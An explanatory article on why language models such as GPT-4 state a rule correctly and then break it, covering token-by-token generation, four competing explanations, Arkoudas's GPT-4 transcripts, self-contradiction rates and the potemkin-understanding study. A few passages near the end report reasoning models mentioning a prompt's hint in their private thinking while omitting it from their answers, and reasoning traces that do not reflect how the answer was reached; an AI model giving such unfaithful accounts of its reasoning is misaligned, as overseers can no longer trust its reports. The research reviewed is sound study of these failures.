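# Why language models such as GPT-4 can explain a problem correctly and then get it wrong in the same answer

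## How a model writes an answer, and four explanations for a sudden failure

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, over and over, what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. Sometimes a model states a rule, a method or a definition correctly and then breaks it within the same answer. Suppose a user asks whether 2100 will be a leap year and gets this reply:

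> A year is a leap year if it divides by 4, except that a year ending in 00 must also divide by 400. The year 2100 divides by 4, so it is a leap year, and February 2100 will have 29 days.

This answer is invented, but published GPT-4 transcripts contain real ones with the same pattern. The first sentence states the rule correctly, but the second applies only half of it. Because 2100 ends in 00 and is not divisible by 400, February 2100 will have 28 days.

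A person who can explain a concept correctly can usually use it too. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that this is because people misunderstand a concept in only a few regular ways. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will write every haiku wrong in the same way. So an examiner who hears a correct definition learns a good deal about how the person would use the concept. The examiner learns much less from a language model's correct definition if the model can go wrong in ways that no person does.

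### Writing one token at a time

A model reads and writes tokens, each a word or part of a word. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a philosophical paper on whether language models have mental states, gives the example of "strawberry", which may reach a model as "str", "aw" and "berry". The model doesn't receive the letters directly, so miscounting them is closer to a failure of eyesight than of reasoning.

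For each new token, the model takes in all the text so far, including the user's question, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Melanie Mitchell, in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, uses the opening "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he". Here "deserved" and "expected" should come out as likely, "grapes" and "apocalypse" as very unlikely. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This is autoregressive generation. With $x$ for the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

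$$p(y_1,\dots,y_T \mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Each factor depends on $y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}$, the text the model has already written. The model uses this text as input whether or not it is correct.

The software usually picks each token at random according to the probabilities, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens, and at temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely one. Suppose that after "The year 2100 divides by 4," the model gives "but" a probability of 0.8 and "so" a probability of 0.2 (the figures are made up). About four answers in five will go on to the exception and probably come out right. The others get "so", and the rest of the sentence has to continue from there.

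Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* that each token in an autoregressive model depends on the tokens before it and cannot influence them. If a user asks how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800 and wants the answer before the reasoning, an autoregressive model has one token in which to get the count right, however good the reasoning it writes afterwards. DiffusionGemma, the Google DeepMind system they study, is instead a text diffusion model, which drafts a block of many tokens at once and can change any of them while it refines the draft.

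*Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026), a preprint that proposes training models to correct their output segment by segment, overstates this point by saying that the model itself cannot roll back an early error. The model cannot remove a token it has written, but it can correct the error later in the answer. For example, it can write "wait, 2100 ends in 00, so the exception applies" and finish correctly, with the mistake still in the text. But it has to generate the correction as a likely continuation of a passage that has just asserted the opposite.

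### Training, and the models in question

Training determines which continuations are likely. In pre-training, developers have the model predict the next token across a huge amount of text and adjust its weights (the strengths of its internal connections) to make the real next token more probable. Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the main methods. Supervised fine-tuning continues the training on chosen examples. Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards outputs that people prefer. A newer kind of reinforcement learning gives "verifiable rewards" on tasks such as mathematics and code, where answers can be checked for correctness.

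A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer. It can help because, through the loop described above, the written steps become input that later tokens can build on. A reasoning model is one that developers have trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* prints two answers to a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. The model without reasoning opens with "sugar cube" and then strains to make each line fit, conceding that sugar is white but saying that it looks dark in coffee. The reasoning model checks a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the lines before it settles on the coffee bean. The chain of thought let the model write out some of the work before it committed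 to an answer. This doesn't guarantee a correct answer, since reasoning models also produce irrelevant or repetitive chains.

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, predates reasoning models. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a transformer (the neural network design behind most current language models) that OpenAI pre-trained to predict the next token and then fine-tuned with human feedback. OpenAI did not disclose the model's size or the details of its architecture and training data. It reported a score around the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam, but warned that GPT-4 "still is not fully reliable" and makes reasoning errors. GPT-4 could write a chain of thought when a prompt called for one, and OpenAI used such prompts when it tested the model on grade-school mathematics.

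GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3 all start answering almost immediately, as GPT-4 does, unless the prompt asks for steps. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 began the change to reasoning models, and the later GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 can reason at length before they answer. In June 2026, Engels and colleagues described most frontier systems as autoregressive reasoning models. GPT-4's successors therefore still generate text one token at a time, but they can produce much more of it between the question and the answer.

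### Failures that look alike

In the leap-year reply, the model states the rule and breaks it within a few words. People often confuse this kind of failure with two others, but evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

A model's answer to the same question can vary between tries. In an example from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in three attempts at the same question, although the prompt asked for an answer only if the model knew it. Sampling is the obvious cause, but commercial services can return different answers even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why. Computers round their sums, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on how many requests the server is processing together, which no single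 user can see or control. If two tokens are nearly tied, this small difference could plausibly change which one the model picks.

Each of those answers may be consistent within itself, so variation between tries is a separate failure from self-contradiction. Because of this variation, a single transcript of the leap-year reply would show that the failure can happen, but not how often it does.

"Jagged intelligence" refers to uneven ability across tasks. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, brought the term into use on 25 July 2024 to describe models that solve complex mathematics problems but struggle with very simple ones. His example was asking which number is bigger, 9.11 or 9.9. O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, quotes Karpathy's post and suggests that he took the image from a 2023 paper by Ethan Mollick and others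 on a "jagged technological frontier". The Indian Express quotes Karpathy as writing that in people, much knowledge and problem-solving ability is correlated and grows together from birth to adulthood. The same article gives a newer example, in which several chatbots advised a man to walk to a repair shop 50 metres away, although he needed to take his car there.

The unevenness comes partly from gaps in the training data. *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) gives the example of a puzzle in which a player slides fifteen numbered tiles into order. Random shuffles almost never produce a board one move from the solution, so a model trained only on random shuffles gets practically no examples of the easiest boards.

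A model with a jagged profile need not contradict itself. It could compare decimals badly and explain the comparison equally badly. But *Comprehension Without Competence* (Zhang, 2025) reports correct explanations alongside wrong answers for Karpathy's pair of numbers. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o both called 9.11 the larger, yet both described the correct method when asked how to compare decimals. This is a looser case than the leap-year reply, because the models described the method and compared the numbers in response to different questions. In the leap-year reply, the correct rule is already part of the model's input when the model breaks it.

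### Four accounts

Such a failure may not mean that the model lacks the ability. *Deflating Deflationism* uses the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence (the internal ability) and performance (the observed behaviour). A speaker who knows the grammar of a language still makes mistakes when tired or distracted. Millière and Rathkopf, whose 2024 work the paper draws on, identify incidental task demands, limits on computation, and interference between internal mechanisms as the counterparts of tiredness and distraction in language models. Researchers disagree about which of these, if any, causes the failures, and their explanations fall into four broad groups.

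The **retrieval account** is that the model recalled or imitated a correct explanation and never had a method it could apply. This is easy to imagine for leap years, since the rule appears in reference works in much the same words each time. "Divides by 4, so it is a leap year" must be a common pattern too, because it gives the right result for most years. In a subtler version, which Zhang attributes to Dziri and colleagues (2023), the model recalls fragments of worked computations and joins them together. If the retrieval account is right, the model should do better on familiar problems. It should do well on 1900 and 2000, the stock examples, and worse on 2300, though the rule is no harder to apply there. Small changes to a well-known problem should cause errors even when the method stays the same. Writing out more steps should help only where those steps are familiar.

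According to the **execution account**, the model has the method but fails to carry it out. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that when simple tasks are made longer, models fail because they make mistakes in execution, not because they cannot reason. A model can do only a limited amount of computation per token, and each extra step is another chance to make a mistake. Errors should therefore become more frequent as the number of steps grows, and less frequent when the model writes out its steps or uses a calculator for the arithmetic. Repeating the rule in the prompt should help little, because the model already has the rule. The leap-year reply is a slightly awkward case for this account, since two divisions and one exception are not much work. A defender of the account could answer that the model did not write out the division by 400, so it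 had to do that check while choosing a single word.

The **commitment account** attributes later errors to the text the model has already written. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, proposed that a model which has made a false statement will go on to justify it with further false claims, including claims that it can separately recognise as incorrect. If so, the same model should flag the leap-year error when a user pastes the sentence into a new conversation. Models should also do worse when they must give the answer before the reasoning. Deleting the faulty sentence and letting the model continue from there should often produce a correct answer. The account explains why a model builds on a mistake, but not why it makes the first one.

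On the **separate-mechanisms account**, a model uses different, poorly coordinated processes to explain a task and to do it. Zhang calls this "computational split-brain syndrome", by analogy with patients who can describe an action that they cannot perform. He argues that next-token training teaches a model to predict both the description of a procedure and a worked example of it, but that nothing makes the description guide the example. If so, skill at explaining and skill at doing should vary independently from model to model, having the model state the rule first should help little, and measurements inside the model should find different components active in the two tasks. Zhang also makes a much stronger claim, which one can reject while still accepting separate mechanisms, that the architecture rules out reliable execution at any scale. He confines his analysis to models without tools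 or explicit reasoning steps, and says that extending it to reasoning models still needs empirical validation.

These explanations are alternatives for any one error, but different errors can have different explanations. A wrong digit deep in a long multiplication suggests execution, while a stock answer to an altered riddle suggests retrieval. More than one explanation can apply to a single reply. In the leap-year case, an imperfectly recalled pattern or an unlucky draw could have produced the word "so", and commitment could then have produced the 29 days in February.

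## What transcripts and counts of contradictions show

The most direct evidence of these failures is the text models write. Some researchers read individual answers closely, while others collect many answers and count the contradictions.

### Three answers from GPT-4

In the position paper *GPT-4 Can't Reason*, Arkoudas (2023) tested GPT-4 on 21 simple reasoning problems and printed the exchanges word for word. He made up most of the problems and altered the familiar ones to avoid contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data. Contamination can let a model repeat an answer without working it out. By his marking, GPT-4 solved none of the 21. The version of the paper on Preprints.org had not been peer reviewed.

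In one problem, Arkoudas wrote the letter p with 27 negation signs in front of it and asked how many times p is negated. GPT-4 answered 28. It then correctly explained that two negations cancel out, so p is negated overall only if dividing the number of signs by 2 leaves a remainder. Since 28 divided by 2 is exactly 14, GPT-4 concluded that the formula is equivalent to plain p. But 27 signs make 13 pairs with one left over, so the formula means "not p". Arkoudas repeated the question several times and told GPT-4 to count carefully. The counts varied widely and included 50 and 54. Both are even, so the same rule would again have led to the wrong conclusion.

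GPT-4 gives the right rule here and applies it correctly to 28. Only the count is wrong, so the answer doesn't contradict itself. This fits the execution account quite well. Counting a row of identical signs may also be harder for a model than it looks, because a single token can contain several signs, just as it can contain several letters of "strawberry".

Another problem produced a real contradiction. Entropy measures uncertainty, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. Two separate tosses have 2 bits between them. If someone tapes the coins together so that they always land the same way up, the pair has only 1 bit, because one coin reveals the other. Dependence between variables can lower their joint entropy but never raise it above the sum:

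$$H(X_1,\dots,X_n)\le H(X_1)+\dots+H(X_n)$$

Arkoudas asked GPT-4 under what conditions the joint entropy can exceed the sum. It never can, but GPT-4 first wrote that it can when the variables depend on each other. GPT-4 then wrote out the inequality above and correctly added that the two sides are equal only for independent variables. Its last sentence repeated the original claim, which the inequality rules out. When Arkoudas pointed out the contradiction, GPT-4 withdrew the claim. Because the wrong claim came before the correct rule, the commitment account could explain why GPT-4 repeated the claim at the end, but not why it made the claim initially.

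The third example is about colouring a graph, a set of points (vertices) with lines (edges) joining some of them. Arkoudas listed twelve edges among six vertices and asked GPT-4 to colour each vertex red or green so that no edge joined two vertices of the same colour. This is impossible because vertices 0, 2 and 4 are all joined to one another and so need three colours. GPT-4 first described the graph as complete, meaning that every vertex is joined to every other. That was false, since a complete graph on six vertices has fifteen edges. A complete graph would also have made the task impossible, since it would need six colours. GPT-4 nevertheless coloured the vertices alternately red and green and wrote that the colouring worked. As its check, it wrote that vertex 0 was red and its neighbours were "green, red, green, red, and green".

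When Arkoudas asked GPT-4 what it knew about complete graphs, it gave the correct definition and a long list of facts, including the number of colours they need. He concluded that it had memorised this information but could not use it, which is the retrieval account.

The wording of these last two questions may have contributed to the errors. Asking when something can happen suggests that it sometimes can, and asking for a colouring suggests that one exists. To answer correctly, GPT-4 had to apply a rule and also reject the question's premise. But the wording can't be the whole explanation, because Arkoudas then asked for a colouring with three colours, which does exist, and GPT-4 got it wrong twice. (Only three pairs of vertices have no edge between them, so each pair can have its own colour.)

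### From repeated errors to missing competence

Arkoudas draws a much larger conclusion from his transcripts, that GPT-4 is "utterly incapable of reasoning". He judges it by the standard he would apply to a person. Anyone can slip when careless or tired, he argues, but people promptly correct such slips. If a person made the errors in his transcripts and kept making them under repeated questioning, he would conclude that the person lacked basic concepts, such as set membership or what it means for one statement to follow from others. Even a long list of correct answers to other problems wouldn't change his mind, because he would suspect memorisation or cheating.

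One objection is that Arkoudas chose the problems. GPT-3.5, GPT-4's predecessor, had already failed at least two of them, a scheduling problem and a seating puzzle. Arkoudas expects to be accused of cherry-picking and replies that looking for faults always involves selection, and that a buyer who finds a flat tyre on a car doesn't care that the other three are fine.

The reply supports one of Arkoudas's two claims, that GPT-4 does not reason well enough to serve as a ready-made component in science, medicine or engineering. A few failures on simple problems are strong evidence against relying on it there. The reply gives less support to his other claim, that GPT-4 lacks the reasoning competence of an average person. Testing that claim requires knowing how often people fail the same problems, and Arkoudas reports no results from people. One of the 21 problems is a version of the Wason selection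 task, a card puzzle that is famous because most people get it wrong. Arkoudas himself says that reasoning takes training, and he compares untrained reasoners to people who sing in the shower.

Arkoudas warns that GPT-4 may answer the same prompt differently on another run. He says that in his experience the errors "tend to be robust", but he gives no rates, so a reader can't tell how often GPT-4 would give the entropy answer.

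Researchers disagree most deeply about whether human error patterns are a guide to what a machine lacks. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) start from the distinction between competence and performance. They argue that researchers routinely warn against inferring competence from a model's successes but are much less careful about inferring incompetence from its failures. They call this second mistake "auxiliary oversight" because it overlooks causes of failure unrelated to the ability being tested.

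The way a test asks its question can be one such cause. Millière and Rathkopf cite work by Hu and Frank, who tested models' grasp of grammar. They asked the model which of two sentences was better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", and also compared the probabilities the model assigned to the two sentences. Comparing probabilities often gave better results than asking explicitly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) similarly says that a model that cannot answer a test in the required format may still give the right completion a higher probability.

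A model may also have too little computation available. Geiping and colleagues built an experimental model that can refine its internal state repeatedly before it produces a word. They gave it a sentence about someone who couldn't fit glow sticks into some mason jars and needed larger ones, and the model had to fill in which of the two things had been too big. After a few rounds of refinement, the model favoured "jars", and after more rounds it favoured "glow sticks". A third possibility is that a network has learned a general method but memorised answers interfere with it.

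Arkoudas accepts the distinction between slips and missing competence, and adds a way to tell them apart. Slips are occasional and people correct them, whereas missing competence shows up again and again. This test is reasonable for people, whose tiredness and distraction come and go. But the obstacles that Millière and Rathkopf describe can be permanent in a model. A model that can't count reliably will keep failing tasks that involve counting, however well it understands the rest. A persistent error is therefore weaker evidence of missing competence in a model than in a person.

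The negation problem is a good candidate for this defence. Millière and Rathkopf discuss a similar dispute over letter puzzles, which models solved less well when researchers scrambled the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version required counting positions, which models do badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter. GPT-4 may likewise have understood double negation and failed only at counting the signs.

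The entropy answer is harder to defend this way. GPT-4 had already written that one quantity is at most another, and only had to infer that the first is never greater. That inference is the ability being tested, so it can't also be an incidental obstacle. Interference might still explain the error, but someone would have to show this by looking inside the model. Millière and Rathkopf treat failures, like successes, as evidence that further findings can overturn, and they don't claim that every failure can be excused.

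*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) questions whether it is fair to count every slip against a model, since linguists usually disregard people's slips when they judge whether someone knows a grammar. A comparison could excuse slips by both people and models, or count them for both, but excusing only people's slips biases it in their favour.

Arkoudas's results are from 2023, and GPT-4's successors reason better. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of the GPT series, reports further gains with GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, though it notes that scores can depend considerably on the wording, the available tools and the method of evaluation. The review didn't rerun the 21 problems, so it doesn't show whether later models solve them. The newest models probably wouldn't fail most of them, but that is an extrapolation from other tests. Even a perfect score today would be hard to interpret, because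 the problems and their solutions have been public since August 2023 and may now be in the training data.

### How often models contradict themselves

Mündler, He and colleagues (2023), in *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of Large Language Models*, report that 17.7% of the sentences ChatGPT wrote involved a self-contradiction. This figure is not the share of sentences that contradict something else in the same text.

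Researchers had four models each write three encyclopaedia-style descriptions of 30 subjects, for a total of 360 descriptions. For each sentence, they gave the model the preceding text and asked it to write another sentence stating the same sort of fact. In one example, ChatGPT first wrote that the computer scientist William T. Freeman was born on 15 August 1955, then gave the year as 1960 on the second attempt. He was born in 1957. A person reading the description would have seen only the first sentence.

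Three of the paper's authors did the marking, with two judging each case independently and then discussing any disagreements. By this measure, GPT-4 contradicted itself on 15.7% of its sentences, Llama2-70B-Chat on 19.0% and Vicuna-13B on 22.9%.

This is closer to DeepSeek-V3 giving three different dates in three attempts than to the leap-year reply, and it probably has a different cause from that reply. In 63.1% of ChatGPT's contradictions, both sentences were false, which suggests that the model didn't have the fact and was guessing. In the leap-year reply, the model had just written the rule, so it wasn't missing a fact. In a separate test on short factual questions, giving ChatGPT relevant text to consult reduced the share of cases in which an automatic check flagged contradictions from 18.2% to 12.7%.

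Mündler and colleagues also tested whether ChatGPT could spot contradictions between pairs of sentences from its own descriptions. It found 83.2% of the real contradictions, and 84.2% of the pairs it flagged were real ones. So ChatGPT could usually recognize a conflict when a prompt showed it both sentences and asked about them. The commitment account depends on models having this ability, but the result doesn't show that they fail to use it while writing.

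### When the steps and the answer disagree

Other studies compare a model's written steps with its final answer. *Self-Contradictory Reasoning Evaluation and Detection* (2023) distinguishes correct reasoning that ends in a wrong answer, wrong reasoning that ends in a correct answer, and reasoning that contradicts itself along the way. It counts a whole chain of reasoning as incorrect if it contains a single false statement or fallacy. By this standard, GPT-4's answer about negation signs is wrong reasoning with a wrong answer, while its entropy answer is self-contradictory reasoning. Both would count as the same failure if only final answers were scored.

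Looking only at final answers would also miss faulty reasoning that leads to a correct answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for illogical shortcuts in correct answers to mathematics problems. From a set of 215 problems, the researchers kept those that each model had answered correctly. A language model flagged suspicious steps using eight criteria, and the researchers then reviewed the responses by hand. They found fewer shortcuts in reasoning models than in other models, but treat their rates as a lower bound because the samples were small.

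The researchers also had models retry the questions that had produced a confirmed shortcut. A shortcut appeared in 65% of the new answers, against a baseline of 18.8%. This suggests that shortcuts aren't just bad luck in sampling, which would make them about equally common on every question. Arkoudas's impression that the errors he found were robust is therefore plausible, though he tested different models and saw a different kind of error. The strongest models in the study, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also rated their own steps as clearly illogical when asked to grade them.

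A reasoning model can also mention something in its private thinking and leave it out of its visible answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) looked at whether models mention a hint that a prompt contains. In 55.4% of cases the model mentioned the hint in its thinking but not in its answer, and the reverse happened in 0.5%. These are omissions, not contradictions, so the 55.4% figure doesn't measure how often models draw wrong conclusions from correct steps.

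### Right answers that models abandon

A reasoning model has more room than GPT-4 to correct a mistake before it answers, but also to give up something correct. Reasoning models can drop a promising line of thought too early and move on to another, which Wang and colleagues named "underthinking" in 2025.

*Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) found a related failure with questions that lack information needed to solve them. Such a question might, for example, ask how much change a customer should get without saying how much they paid. The right response is to say that the question has no answer. The researchers split each chain of thought at its blank lines and checked every step for signs of doubt. Most of the reasoning models wrote very early on that the question might be unsolvable, but they stuck to this in only a small share of cases. Otherwise they kept reasoning at length,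 and they seldom declined to answer. This resembles Arkoudas's impossible colouring task, except that these models expressed the right doubt before dropping it.

Reasoning models may, however, go wrong more often by failing to correct an early mistake than by abandoning a good start. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) compared the answer a model would give after only its first reasoning step with its final answer, treating the word "Alternatively" as the sign of a new step. The first step usually resembled the final conclusion, and when it was wrong, the final answer was likely to be wrong too. When the first step was right, models still wrote a great deal more before they answered.

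### The same text can have different causes

None of this evidence identifies the cause of a particular failure. GPT-4's graph-colouring answer, for example, fits all four accounts. GPT-4 may have recalled facts about complete graphs and a stock alternating pattern, without any method for checking edges (retrieval). It may have had a method but failed to work through all twelve edges (execution). It may have defended the colouring only because it had already written it down (commitment). Or the process that produces facts about complete graphs may have had little influence on the one that assigned the colours (separate mechanisms).

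*Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) describes similar-looking outputs with a known cause. The researchers wanted realistic examples of how students go wrong, so they gave a model a wrong answer and had it write reasoning that led there. In one case the model correctly worked out 18, then changed the calculation for no good reason and arrived at 36. In another it correctly reached 10, then subtracted to get 4. The model was following the prompt, but someone who saw only these outputs might think it had lost track of the problem.

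The step that looks like the mistake may not have affected the answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) estimated when a model had settled on its answer and examined about 168,000 steps that didn't match this estimate. About 58% of them came after the model appeared to have settled, though many still read like normal reasoning. Replacing the text of such steps barely changed the accuracy of the final answers.

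To tell the accounts apart, a researcher has to change something and see whether the answer changes. If Arkoudas had told GPT-4 that there were 27 negation signs, he could have seen from its reply whether the miscount was the only obstacle. Deleting the first sentence of the entropy answer and letting GPT-4 continue from the inequality would have tested whether that sentence caused the last one.

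## Tests that ask a model to explain a concept and then use it

A paired test gives a model two tasks on the same concept, usually explaining it and using it, and the researcher compares the answers. The researcher chooses the tasks and can repeat the comparison for many concepts, which someone reading a finished transcript can't do.

Mancoridis and colleagues open their 2025 paper with an example from GPT-4o. They asked it what an ABAB rhyme scheme is, and it answered correctly that the first and third lines rhyme, as do the second and fourth. They then gave it a four-line poem with one word missing. The first line ended in "out", the second in "frost" and the fourth in "lost". The third read "Lies a lonely cat, sitting", followed by a blank. GPT-4o filled the blank with "soft". When the researchers asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it correctly said that they don't rhyme.

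The commitment account explains this mistake poorly. The researchers wrote everything before the blank, so GPT-4o had no earlier error of its own to stay consistent with. The retrieval account fits better, since a definition of ABAB is easy to recall from training text. The execution account also fits, because GPT-4o had to find a word that suited a sitting cat and rhymed with "out", and a model receives tokens, not sounds. "Soft" comes close to rhyming with "frost" and "lost", so GPT-4o may have matched the wrong pair of lines.

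### Why a short exam works for people

Developers often test models on exams written for people, such as the AP exams that American high school students take for college credit. An exam contains only a tiny fraction of the questions one could ask about a subject. But people misunderstand a subject in only a few regular ways, so an examiner can choose questions that expose each misunderstanding.

Mancoridis and colleagues make this precise as follows. Let $\mathcal{X}$ be the set of all texts relevant to a concept, including possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function $f:\mathcal{X}\to\{0,1\}$ that marks each text as valid (1) or invalid (0). Exactly one interpretation, $f^*$, is correct. The set $\mathcal{F}_h$ contains every interpretation that a person might hold. A keystone set is a smallest possible set of texts $S$ for which the following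 is true:

$$\text{if } f\in\mathcal{F}_h \text{ and } f(x)=f^*(x) \text{ for every } x\in S, \text{ then } f=f^*$$

In other words, a person who gets everything in the keystone set right must have the concept right.

Suppose that people only ever have two ideas of what a haiku is. Some correctly think the lines have five, seven and five syllables, and others think they have five, eight and five. A single poem with lines of five, eight and five syllables is then a keystone set, because any person who rejects it must have the correct idea. But suppose a model accepts every three-line poem about nature unless the middle line has eight syllables. The model passes the test by rejecting this poem, but its idea of a haiku is one that no person has, since it would accept a poem about a frog with three syllables in each line.

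A model has potemkin understanding if its interpretation agrees with $f^*$ on a keystone set but differs elsewhere. Each text where the two differ is a potemkin. The name comes from Potemkin villages, façades built to suggest something solid behind them.

If $\mathcal{F}_l$ is the set of interpretations that models might hold, human exams are valid tests for models when $\mathcal{F}_l=\mathcal{F}_h$, though it would be enough for $\mathcal{F}_l$ to be a subset of $\mathcal{F}_h$. Even when this condition fails, benchmark scores still predict performance on similar questions. As Mancoridis and colleagues note, a model that gets 95% on one random sample of AP questions should get about 95% on another. But we can't predict from that score how well the model will use the concept outside the exam.

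This definition does not exclude slips. If someone who knows what ABAB means writes one careless rhyme, that rhyme counts as a potemkin on a strict reading, because $f$ and $f^*$ differ on it. A potemkin is therefore a pattern of right and wrong answers that could come from a missing concept or from one of the incidental obstacles that Millière and Rathkopf describe.

The definition also assumes that a model has one fixed interpretation, $f$. GPT-4o's answers don't fit any single $f$, because it offered "soft" as a rhyme for "out" and then rejected it.

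### Seven models and 32 concepts

To find out how common potemkins are, Mancoridis and colleagues chose 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory (the mathematics of strategic choice) and 11 psychological biases. They asked seven models to define each one, and the researchers marked the 224 definitions themselves. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2-VL and DeepSeek-R1, which is the only reasoning model in the group.

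Each model then had to use the concepts in three ways:

- In classification, the model said whether an example was a true instance of the concept. The researchers wrote some of the literary examples and took others from recent poetry competitions, choosing poems newer than the models' training data to avoid contamination. Economics PhD students wrote the game-theory examples. For the biases, the model read posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and judged whether the writer showed a particular bias.
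- In generation, the model wrote an example that met extra conditions.
- In editing, the model changed an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept, for instance by filling a gap in a haiku.

The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Where a model's definition was correct, the researchers calculated its potemkin rate on each task. Across all the models, the rates were 0.55 for classification, 0.40 for generation and 0.40 for editing. (The conference version by Mancoridis and colleagues prints 0.44 for classification, but the seven models' figures in the same table average 0.55.)

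The classification figure is on a different scale from the other two. A model can get half of all yes-or-no questions right by guessing, so the researchers doubled the share of wrong answers in classification. If a model knows the answers to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses the rest, it gets $(1-k)/2$ of all the questions wrong, and doubling this gives $1-k$, the share it had to guess. A rate of 0.55 therefore means that the models got about 27.5% of the classification questions wrong. The researchers did not double the other two figures, so 0.40 means 40% wrong.

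*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critique posted on an online forum, objects that the doubling makes the results look worse and harder to interpret. The doubling has a sound purpose, but a reader who takes 0.55 as the share of wrong answers will think the models were wrong twice as often as they were. The critique also mistakenly halves the generation and editing figures, which were not doubled, and so reports 0.20 where the models were wrong 40% of the time.

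### What the wrong answers have in common

The overall rates hide large differences between subjects. This table averages the seven models' results, with the doubling removed from classification:

| Subject | Wrong in classification | Wrong in generation | Wrong in editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

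The models did worst at recognising psychological biases but best at writing examples of them. In game theory it was the other way round. If the models simply lacked the concepts they defined, they would probably do badly at both tasks. The reversal suggests that much of the difficulty lies in the particular tasks.

The extra conditions in the game-theory prompts are a likely cause of failures. A prompt could ask for a game with three options per player, no repeated number in the payoff table and an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (outcomes where nobody can do better without someone else doing worse). A model may know what Pareto-optimal means and still fail to construct such a table, as the execution account predicts. Prompts for symmetric games could also include the condition that no number appear twice, whichever player it belongs to. That looks impossible, because both players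 in a symmetric game get the same payoff whenever they make the same choice, so some numbers have to appear twice. This conflict affects at most 7 of the 63 game-theory answers, so it can't explain most of the failures.

The samples are also small. Each model wrote only one example per concept, so Gemini 2.0 Flash's 100% failure rate in game theory is based on at most nine answers. In the editing task, 630 of the 791 marked answers were about game theory, so the overall rate of 0.40 is a poor measure of how the models did on poems or biases.

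The psychological biases have a different problem, because whether a Reddit post shows a bias such as "naive cynicism" can be a matter of opinion. Three psychologists judged each post, and Mancoridis and colleagues took the majority view as the right answer. A model that disagreed with the majority might have misunderstood the bias, or it might have read the post differently, as a psychologist in the minority would have.

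This could matter a lot. DeepSeek-R1 got only 9% of the game-theory classifications wrong, where the right answer follows from the definition, but 41% of those on biases.

### Would a person do better?

A potemkin is supposed to be a mistake that no one who understood the concept would make, so the argument depends on what people would do. But Mancoridis and colleagues did not measure how often people fail the same tasks. They answered the objection that the tasks might be too hard for people with examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept wouldn't make.

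Some of these examples are persuasive. GPT-4o correctly stated that any two sides of a triangle must together be longer than the third. It then failed to give a possible length for the third side of a triangle whose other sides are 7 and 2, although any length between 5 and 9 would be correct. It also correctly explained what an uncle is, but gave the wrong answer when asked whether a family included an uncle and nephew. The family was described as two brothers, their mother, their sister and one brother's wife, with no mention of a nephew.

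But the researchers picked these examples because they look unlike human mistakes, so the examples can't show how often such mistakes occur. The researchers also told GPT-4o to answer the triangle question with only a number, so it couldn't work out the answer in writing. The forum critic also regrets the lack of a human comparison, but guesses that people would fail less often than the models and accepts the results as some evidence that models generalise badly. That seems fair, though without the comparison nobody knows how large the difference is.

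A human comparison would also test whether a correct definition should count as a keystone. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* points out that students memorise definitions and standard problems to pass exams without understanding them deeply. Someone could recite the definition of a mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium (a situation where players choose at random and none gains by changing the odds) without being able to find one. If so, people also define concepts correctly and then misapply them, and doing this is not evidence that a model misunderstands in a way no human would.

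Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated this and simulated harder exams, which required a correct definition and correct answers to up to four classification questions. They then checked how often a model that had passed would answer all ten of a further set of such questions correctly, leaving out models that did no better than chance. The rate was 0.19 when the exam required only the definition and 0.40 when it added four questions. They call the gain modest, since even a model that has passed the harder exam usually gets at least one of the next ten questions wrong.

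Ten correct answers out of ten is a demanding standard, however. If every question were equally hard and the answers were independent, a model that got each one right 85% of the time would get all ten right only about 20% of the time. To get all ten right 40% of the time, it would need to get each one right about 91% of the time. By that rough calculation, the extra questions pick out cases in which the model is more reliable, but passing either exam doesn't guarantee that it understands the concept.

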